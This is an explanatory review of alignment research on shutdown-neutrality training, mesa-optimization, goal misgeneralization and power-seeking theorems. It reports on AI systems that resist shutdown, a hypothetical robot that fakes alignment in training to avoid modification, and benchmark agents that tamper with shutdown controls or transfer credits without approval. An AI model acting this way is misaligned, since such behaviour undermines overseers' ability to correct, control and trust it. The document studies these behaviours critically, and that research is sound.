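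A training method called DReST turns this condition into a reward. The agent plays the same small game repeatedly, and its reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can at each length. Thorstad describes experiments, published by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in 2026, in which agents move around a grid and can delay shutdown by stepping on a button.

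The researchers scored the agents in two ways. *Neutrality* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L = l)\, \log_2 \Pr(L = l).$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* compares the coins collected with the most possible in a run of the same length. Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures.

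Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still collect far fewer coins than it could. If a short run offers at most 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, but its Usefulness score is still perfect because it collects every coin available in the run length it chooses. The absolute loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the longer run increases.

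The relative loss is limited in this example, since an agent that chooses the long run half the time gets at least half the coins. With ten equally likely lengths, though, it could lose up to about 90%. The objection matters most for long jobs in which the agent has to keep itself running. For example, a neutral robot with a week of work ahead has no reason to prefer recharging its battery over letting it run out.

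Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they think the expected number of coins captures ordinary usefulness better. Thorstad reads this as accepting some loss of competence in return for safer shutdown behaviour. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely shutdown resistance is without it, and he argues that the existing theorems and experiments don't settle how likely that is.

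### Grades

The corrigibility paper gave later researchers the question of whether agents will accept shutdown. ShutdownMod takes up this question but does not use the paper's analysis of utility functions. Experiments on language models rarely use utility indifference.

Safe interruptibility is also little used in shutdown tests on language models. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a small environment for studying it, but tests such as ShutdownMod examine trained models and do not measure what those models learned from interruptions.

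Later theory used the off-switch game directly, most clearly in the partially observable version, which keeps its moves and shared payoffs. Experiments borrowed the problem it posed. The Oversight Game kept the choice between acting and deferring but left out uncertainty about human wishes, and ShutdownMod cites the off-switch game only as a possible remedy. Neither set of experiments tested the off-switch game's prediction about uncertainty and human error.

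Thornley's theorem, which came after the main period, was used directly in later experiments. It identified the preferences that cause shutdown problems. The condition on run lengths rules out those preferences, and DReST trains agents to meet it. Thornley helped write both the theory and the experiments, and several earlier cases of direct use also had an author who worked on both.

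## Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization experiments

In the shutdown tests, researchers gave each language model its goal in the conversation. During training, a network might also acquire a goal that nobody chose, even if the reward is exactly what its designers wanted. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced terms for this possibility that later researchers adopted. The paper contains definitions, arguments, a toy model and a conjecture, but proves no theorem.

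### A network that runs its own search

In the paper's terms, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that compares sequences of moves is one example. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's weights. The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*, and it selects networks by the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected reward. If the selected network runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of that search is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened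 to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who care about food and company and sometimes decide not to have children.

*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want. Reward hacking is a failure of outer alignment (see "Formal accounts of imperfect rewards, and experiments on reward hacking"). *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, only the agent that seeks doors still does what the designers intended.

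The paper expresses the difficulty as a pair of equations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Training selects the weights $\theta$ by how well the policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective, while the network selects the policy by its own objective, called the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective therefore affects training only through behaviour. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does, a network that seeks light and one that seeks button presses will act identically. Training that rewards light therefore can't distinguish them, even though the ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp.

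A toy model suggests when training would favour a network that searches. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$, and training spreads what is left evenly over the situations. The best choice of $x$ maximizes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

With $P = 100$ and, for example, $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the best $x$ for two situations is 1, and the learned search contributes only 1 of the 50.5 bits per situation. For 20 situations the best $x$ is 100, and the network's own search provides all the optimization. Varied tasks therefore favour learned search, provided that building a search takes the same amount of optimization however many situations there are. The paper's conjecture, which is even more speculative, is that neither the smallest nor the shallowest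 Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

### Deceptive alignment

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective might behave well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change its objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. The robot runs through the grid five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B during training, its objective is replaced and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three.

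The argument depends on three conditions. The robot's objective must cover future runs as well as the present one. The robot must know that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. If only one run followed training, for instance, the honest and deceptive plans would tie at one visit to B.

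Hubinger and colleagues think an advanced system could meet the second condition by reading about its own situation, as a stock-forecasting system might if its data covered the AI industry. They are less sure about the first, and say it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates.

### From a proposed maze to CoinRun

The 2019 paper contained no experiment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought it would be hard to check whether a given network was one, because researchers can't easily interpret networks and "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define.

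He nevertheless began to ask for experiments soon after the paper appeared. One suggestion in his list, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, was to look for a model that competently pursues a proxy in new situations while doing badly on the true reward. He thought this might require an optimizer built into the network as one of its layers. In a fuller proposal, he described training an agent to reach the end of mazes, marked by a green arrow, and then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that skilfully made its way to the arrow would have kept its capabilities but not the intended objective.

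Within days of Hubinger calling for such a demonstration, Matthew Barnett proposed an environment with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earns a reward and each chest uses up one key. In training, chests would be plentiful and keys scarce, so collecting every key would be a good strategy. In the test, keys would be plentiful and chests scarce. He compared this to people's craving for calories, which evolved when calories were scarce.

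Rohin Shah, who had a similar proposal, disagreed with Hubinger about whether the model would need some sort of internal search. Hubinger thought it would, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. Shah replied that a network could learn rules of thumb that work well in new situations without anything resembling a search, and that an observer could still infer an objective from its behaviour.

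The experiments came from a team that included Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and Lee Sharkey, who met through AI Safety Camp and released a first version in 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they credit one of their maze tasks to Hubinger and the task involving keys to Barnett, and thank Hubinger and Shah for guidance. Sharkey thought of using CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

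The experiments used modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically to test whether agents generalize. A network learned each game from screen images, usually on 100,000 levels.

| Task | Training | Test | Typical behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Runs to the right-hand end and ignores the coin |
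| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Goes to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent still avoided obstacles in levels it had never seen, so its failure was not a general loss of ability. The key-collecting agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen display of keys it already held.

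The coloured-object maze is the least convincing example of goal misgeneralization. Someone who trained an agent to find yellow lines might have wanted it to seek either lines or yellow things, and the training does not distinguish between the two. Langosco and colleagues accept that the result counts as a failure only if the designers meant lines.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The cheese agent needed more varied training. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

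Hubinger had warned that a demonstration could be too easy. If two rewards are exactly equivalent in training, it is unsurprising when the agent pursues the wrong one. The standard version of CoinRun is open to this criticism, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are the same event in training. The cheese results with a wider region are a little less open to it, because the agent used the proxy even though it was imperfect.

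### An objective inferred from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by an agent's behavior. In a new environment, the agent earns little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search, and a mesa-optimizer could have the right objective but pursue it by undesirable means.

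They state this mathematically using *agents and devices*, a 2018 framework by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It asks which explanation makes a path through an environment more probable: that an agent was pursuing some reward, or that a "device" was following fixed responses to what it observed. If $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the average probability of the path $\tau$ over many possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ the average over many possible devices, then goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average,

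$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The team tested this definition on computer-generated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent to paths that led directly to the goal's former location, and 6.7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the CoinRun results use simpler counts of how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. David Krueger proposed the definition after the first version was public, which is further evidence that the main experiments didn't depend on it.

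The learned goal was also not fully unified. The training algorithm uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. If the actor shared this proxy, it should have stopped at the wall even when the researchers made the wall permeable. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Neither part of the network had learned to value the coin, and the two had learned different substitutes. This doesn't fit easily with the 2019 picture of one network with one mesa-objective.

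Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the behavioural approach to systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if quick tuning would make it perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model

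- is capable of the intended goal,
- does not behave consistently with that goal, and
- does behave consistently with some other goal.

Langosco's definition lacks the capability requirement, so it could include an agent that cannot carry out the intended task in the new environment. Shah and colleagues say their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor any desire to pursue it, and they describe their notion of capability as provisional. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, later worked with Kramar on a model of the goals compatible with training ("Power-seeking theorems and tests of instrumental behaviour").

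In one goal misgeneralization experiment, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, an expert partner often shows it the way, and the agent learns to follow the expert and then remember the route. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following the bot and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

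The second example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables in an expression and then evaluates it. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues interpret the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question. One could equally say that the model copied the format of its examples, and the definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

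### Shortcut learning under another name

Robustness researchers, who study how models behave on unfamiliar data, had described very similar failures. A classifier may learn a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Shah and colleagues recount a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolf pictures used for training had snow in them, and the classifier learned to detect snow. In another case, a skin lesion algorithm was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues treat both as goal misgeneralization, with goals such as "detect snow".

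That literature also contained the general explanation. Langosco and colleagues cite 2020 work on *underspecification*, which means that many patterns can explain the training data equally well, so designers may have to supply more information to pick out the right one. They say that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable if the algorithm has a built-in bias towards the wrong pattern. The evolutionary analogy was also available elsewhere, in a 2010 reinforcement learning paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward when trained on a proxy.

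A robustness researcher could therefore have predicted the main CoinRun result. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent may learn to go right, and moving the coin during training should help. The 2019 paper makes the same comparison, describing the fact that training data can't identify one objective as closely analogous to the reason ordinary models fail to generalize.

The word "goal" mainly adds a distinction between ways to fail. An agent that crashes into a wall and an agent that skilfully follows a bad guide both score poorly on unfamiliar levels, but the second can do more damage because it competently pursues the wrong outcome. This distinction is hard to make for an image classifier, where recognizing features and choosing what to recognize are parts of the same output. It is clearer in reinforcement learning, where knowing how an environment works differs from knowing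 what it rewards.

The extreme case of this is the deceptive model, which, unlike a snow detector, performs well in order to avoid being retrained. To predict that a system will behave well under observation and differently afterwards, we have to assume it has an objective, some knowledge of its situation and an ability to plan. Standard accounts of shortcuts don't assume these things. But neither the CoinRun agent nor Gopher gave any evidence of deception, and the deceptive model in Shah and colleagues' paper is hypothetical.

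I think that the rival account explains most of what these experiments observed, but that alignment researchers cared about those observations mostly because of the goal-based account. The word "goal" would be more useful if it helped to predict behaviour across many unfamiliar situations.

### Do the learned goals form a pattern?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target each. They then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight targets, which made 108 agents in all. They put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

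Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young assigned every object a single score for each agent and converted score differences into choice probabilities, as reward models do for human comparisons. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

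This is good evidence that the agents had orderly preferences in unfamiliar mazes, but weaker evidence that they had goals rather than shortcuts. If an agent responds to each colour and shape with a certain strength, adding those strengths would also give each object a score.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about image-processing networks. The tendency isn't universal, since Langosco's agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the targets in both stages shared a feature, such as redness, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new target's other feature. Brown and Young connect this with *gradient starvation*, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others.

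The order of training also mattered. Agents continued to value features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. To explain this, Brown and Young describe what each agent values with a few numbers and simulate how each stage of training would change those numbers. They report that this method predicts the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. The full dataset had 298 agents, some trained with a second object in the maze as a distraction.

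The motivation is that developers train language models in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. It is unknown whether the results carry over to language models, because a maze agent that sees coloured shapes is very different from a language model. If they do, retraining a model on the right goal could leave part of an earlier wrong goal in place.

### Training that reduces the failure

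More varied training is the remedy with the best experimental support. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Longer training episodes can also work. In another of their games, an agent collects apples, and shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and when tested for 200 steps they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

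In each of these cases the researchers knew which proxy to separate from the reward. The 2019 paper explains why this may not scale. If an objective takes $n$ bits to describe, about $2^n$ objectives have shorter descriptions, so there are roughly a million possible simpler alternatives at 20 bits and a billion at 30. One change to the environment can rule out many of them, as moving the coin did, but designers still have to think of the change. Shah's example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, whose designers would have had no reason to train it both with and without a pandemic.

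Shah and colleagues also suggest, as a direction for research, keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. They do not test this, and they warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the models agree. The proposal resembles the use of uncertainty in the off-switch game and inverse reward design, and they cite inverse reward design as related work.

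### Grades

The goal misgeneralization experiments took their problem from the 2019 framework, and the route from Hubinger's and Barnett's proposals to the 2022 paper is unusually well documented. The experimenters adopted the framework's distinction between capabilities that generalize and objectives that don't, which was stated in words. The games, counts and conclusions would all be the same without the framework's definition of a mesa-optimizer, its pair of equations or its toy model.

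Robustness researchers independently recognized that training data can support several rules equally well, and proposed more varied data as a remedy. One of them would probably have found a failure like the one in CoinRun, but it is less certain that they would have treated competent failures as a separate category.

None of the goal misgeneralization experiments tested deceptive alignment. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model pretended to share its trainers' aims, came closer, but it too took at most a problem to study from the 2019 paper. The agents-and-devices framework was used directly, but only in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization and the grid calculation that checked it.

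## Power-seeking theorems and tests of instrumental behaviour

The goal misgeneralization experiments showed that a network can acquire a goal nobody chose, but the researchers learned what the goal was only by watching what the network did. Such a system's behaviour would be easier to predict if most goals led to some of the same actions, and Omohundro argued in 2008 that they do. In 2012 Bostrom put forward a version of this idea called instrumental convergence. He argued that some means improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

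Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals, and the second is that agents with those goals will pursue them. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first power-seeking theorems avoid the gap between these claims by assuming that agents follow an optimal policy for a single reward function, and so take whatever action earns the most reward.

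### What the 2021 theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. The paper first circulated in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2021. Its definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

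Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is over many reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

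The main results depend on symmetries in the environment. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and can reach the states on each side only by making that choice. The right branch *contains a copy* of the left one if swapping some states in pairs turns every pattern of visits available on the left into one available on the right. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of those same states makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

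Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing reward functions within an *orbit*, the set of all reward functions produced by reassigning one function's rewards among the states. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the larger branch as strictly favour the smaller one. If the larger branch also has an extra option that some reward function makes uniquely best, then in some orbits more reward functions strictly favour the larger branch than the smaller one.

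A corollary about shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could remain in a single state forever, then for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most", it does at least as well by ending up somewhere else. Environments often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

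### Three outcomes and six orderings

In a hypothetical example, an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down permanently, and the other opens a workshop where it can either sort screws or paint tiles forever. The three outcomes have average rewards of 2, 1 and 0, in one of six possible orders.

| Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Screws | Tiles | Shutdown |
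| Shutdown | Tiles | Screws | Shutdown |
| Screws | Shutdown | Tiles | Workshop |
| Screws | Tiles | Shutdown | Workshop |
| Tiles | Shutdown | Screws | Workshop |
| Tiles | Screws | Shutdown | Workshop |

Four orderings favour the workshop and two favour shutdown. If the workshop offered $n$ permanent activities, the share of orderings that favour it would be $n/(n+1)$, or 90% for nine activities.

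The agent in this example avoids shutdown because the best outcome is more likely to be somewhere else, not because it wants to survive. It would avoid a room containing only screws for the same reason. This behaviour also depends on how much the agent values later outcomes. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with standing in the workshop doorway, and each is better in half the cases.

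Turner and colleagues note that their proofs cover only finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because a few very large rewards can raise POWER, which is an average, whereas each reward function counts only once towards "most". They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

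They also acknowledged that counting treats every member of an orbit equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. In the workshop example, a designer who wants the agent to shut down can give shutdown the highest reward. They replied that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the requirement that the agent be optimal with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing the agent's parameters, such as its rewards, can redirect its choice. The paper covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with an environment.

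The agent is retargetable away from shutdown if, for every parameter setting that makes it choose shutdown, $n$ different permutations of that setting would each make it choose something else. The settings produced this way must all be different, even when they come from different starting settings. The theorem then implies that, in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings make the agent choose something else as make it choose shutdown.

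The theorem does not require an optimal agent. An agent that always aims for the second-best outcome also chooses the workshop in four of the six orderings in the table, because shutdown is second-best in only two. The theorem does not apply to an agent that presses the shutdown button whatever its rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argued that useful training processes are often retargetable. This is plausible, since developers want a process that can produce a chess player or a translator depending on what they reward. But retargetability is a property of the training process, and it doesn't show which of the possible settings a developer will end up with.

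### Agents that have been through training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied power-seeking in agents whose training has already ruled out many goals. They assume the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, it includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

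The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training does not constrain their rewards. Swapping those rewards between states therefore gives another training-compatible goal. If the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set of training-compatible goals, the probability that it avoids shutdown is at least $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of reachable states that the agent can keep returning to often enough.

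Whether the agent can visit a state often enough depends on the discount factor. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so another state counts only if its discounted visits add up to more than 1. Suppose the agent can visit a charging station on every fifth step. The discounted visits add up to about 1.6 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the station counts, but to only about 0.6 with a factor of 0.8, so it doesn't.

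The result also requires non-negative rewards and a finite environment. Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions, along with the uniform draw, and ask for work that relaxes them.

### The objection to drawing goals evenly

In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad argues against the assumption of a uniform draw. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If her values for these outcomes were drawn at random, she would probably do one of the three bad things, and adding more bad options would make good behaviour even less likely. In fact, she has learned that stealing is wrong, and this guides her even in a new situation.

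Thorstad argues that trained networks generalize similarly, because they learn features such as theft and danger that new situations share with old ones. A model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent that has experienced shutdown requests may likewise apply what it learned to a request in an unfamiliar setting.

His second argument is against the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this solves the problem, because designers can offer every agent a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

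The same trick works on the workshop example. If the shutdown button can be set to leave a red, green or blue light on, and each colour counts as a separate outcome, there are now five outcomes. Each comes first in a fifth of the orderings, so 60% of the orderings favour shutdown, even though the machine is just as inactive after shutdown as before the lights were added.

A defender could reply that the argument doesn't need a perfectly even draw. Suppose training makes goals that put shutdown first ten times as likely as goals that put any particular alternative first. With two alternatives, the chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 67% with an even draw to 17%. With 99 alternatives, it is still 91%. So the dispute is largely about whether the preference that training instils grows as fast as the number of options. Thorstad's examples suggest that it often does. Someone inclined to help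 an old lady across the street doesn't become less likely to help when we point out that he could also rob, blackmail or murder her.

Brown and Young's maze experiments partly support him, because agents with goals drawn uniformly at random wouldn't have shared a tendency to favour shape over colour. But a regular pattern of generalization can still be bad, as it was in CoinRun.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether agents that shut down in one environment still do so in a similar one. If every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the first environment shuts down within an average of $N$ steps, then policies within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in a sufficiently similar environment do so within $N+1$ steps. This guarantee requires that the agent does not "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles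 shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails. For policies like those of language models, which respond smoothly to their inputs, the paper bounds how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change.

### Turner's reservations

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, he said he thought only a very small set of objective functions would avoid catastrophe if an AI maximized them over outcomes. In his 2022 thesis, he suggested that, because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

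Later in 2022, Turner argued that a trained agent may not try to maximize its training reward. The 2021 theorems concern policies that are optimal for a reward function, so if he is right, they may not describe trained agents. A later version of the 2021 paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, includes a footnote with the caveat that reward functions only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He still thinks the theorems offer something interesting about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but he prefers the retargetability paper because it might apply to realistic training.

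Krakovna and Kramar partly answer Turner's reservation by giving the agent a learned goal that can differ from the training reward. They do not answer Thorstad's separate objection, because they still draw that goal uniformly at random.

### Two earlier ways of measuring power-seeking

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write large sets of test questions, including some about whether the tested model wanted more power or objected to being shut down. They found that RLHF could increase a model's stated desire to avoid shutdown. The questions came from ordinary descriptions of such desires and measured what models said about themselves.

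MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, measured agents' actions in 134 text-based adventure games. Scenes were labelled for harmful acts and several kinds of power, such as wealth and social influence, so an agent's score depended on what it gained in the story. The POWER formula would instead have required averaging the best achievable reward over many reward functions at each point in the game. Both tests need only the informal idea that power might be useful or attractive to an AI.

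### Instrumental Choices

The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents take such actions because they are useful. It gave language models seven office and engineering tasks in a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to prevent a cloud service from running out of budget. It can scale services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to finish analyses before a virtual machine closes, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running.

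The prompt states the task but never mentions the shortcut, which the agent can discover from files, logs and tools. Programs check the final state of the system to decide whether the agent took the shortcut. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs in total. After correcting two cases by hand, the researchers found shortcuts in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the number in each variant. The researchers report the first and last counts directly, and the others are calculated from the differences and total they report.

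| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, with rates of 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, and no other model exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a model would do in other tasks. The overall rate also includes runs in which the policy permitted the shortcut.

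In the two variants that permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This is the most informative comparison, and it is decent evidence that they used the shortcut as a means to an end. The written records also support this. A closer review confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. When that route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

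In a follow-up with the Gemini models on blocked tasks, the agent took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either reminding the agent of the policy or giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck reduced this to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

The usefulness comparison tests one part of the informal thesis, that agents will take such actions when they help. It does not test convergence, because each task has one goal, and the researchers acknowledge that usefulness for one task does not establish usefulness across many final goals. They cite the theorems as a reason to regard the question as well defined, but the tasks, variants and scoring would be the same without them. The benchmark does not measure POWER or count the outcomes that a shortcut keeps open.

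### What would test the theorems

A direct test would vary the number of outcomes an action preserves and keep everything else the same, including the instructions. An agent might choose between ending its session and entering a workspace with one, two, four or eight different projects. If the researchers also assigned the agent's goals by randomly shuffling rewards among these outcomes, the theorem implies that it would enter the workspace in 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% of cases. But any competent agent would match those rates just by choosing the outcome with the highest reward, so this version would mainly test whether the agent follows the goals it was given.

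Letting training supply the goals would be more informative. Researchers could train many agents on the same tasks, put each one in an unfamiliar setting with a shutdown option, and compare how often the agents avoid shutdown with Krakovna and Kramar's $n/(n+1)$. They could then split shutdown into several distinguishable but equally inactive states, as in Dreamland. If the agents' choices followed the number of states in both cases, the assumption of an even draw would look much more plausible than Thorstad believes. If the choices hardly changed, his objection would have experimental support.

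MACHIAVELLI, the model-written questions and Instrumental Choices did not vary the number of preserved options in this way. Brown and Young had a suitable population of trained agents, but their test mazes always contained two objects and had no shutdown option.

### Grades

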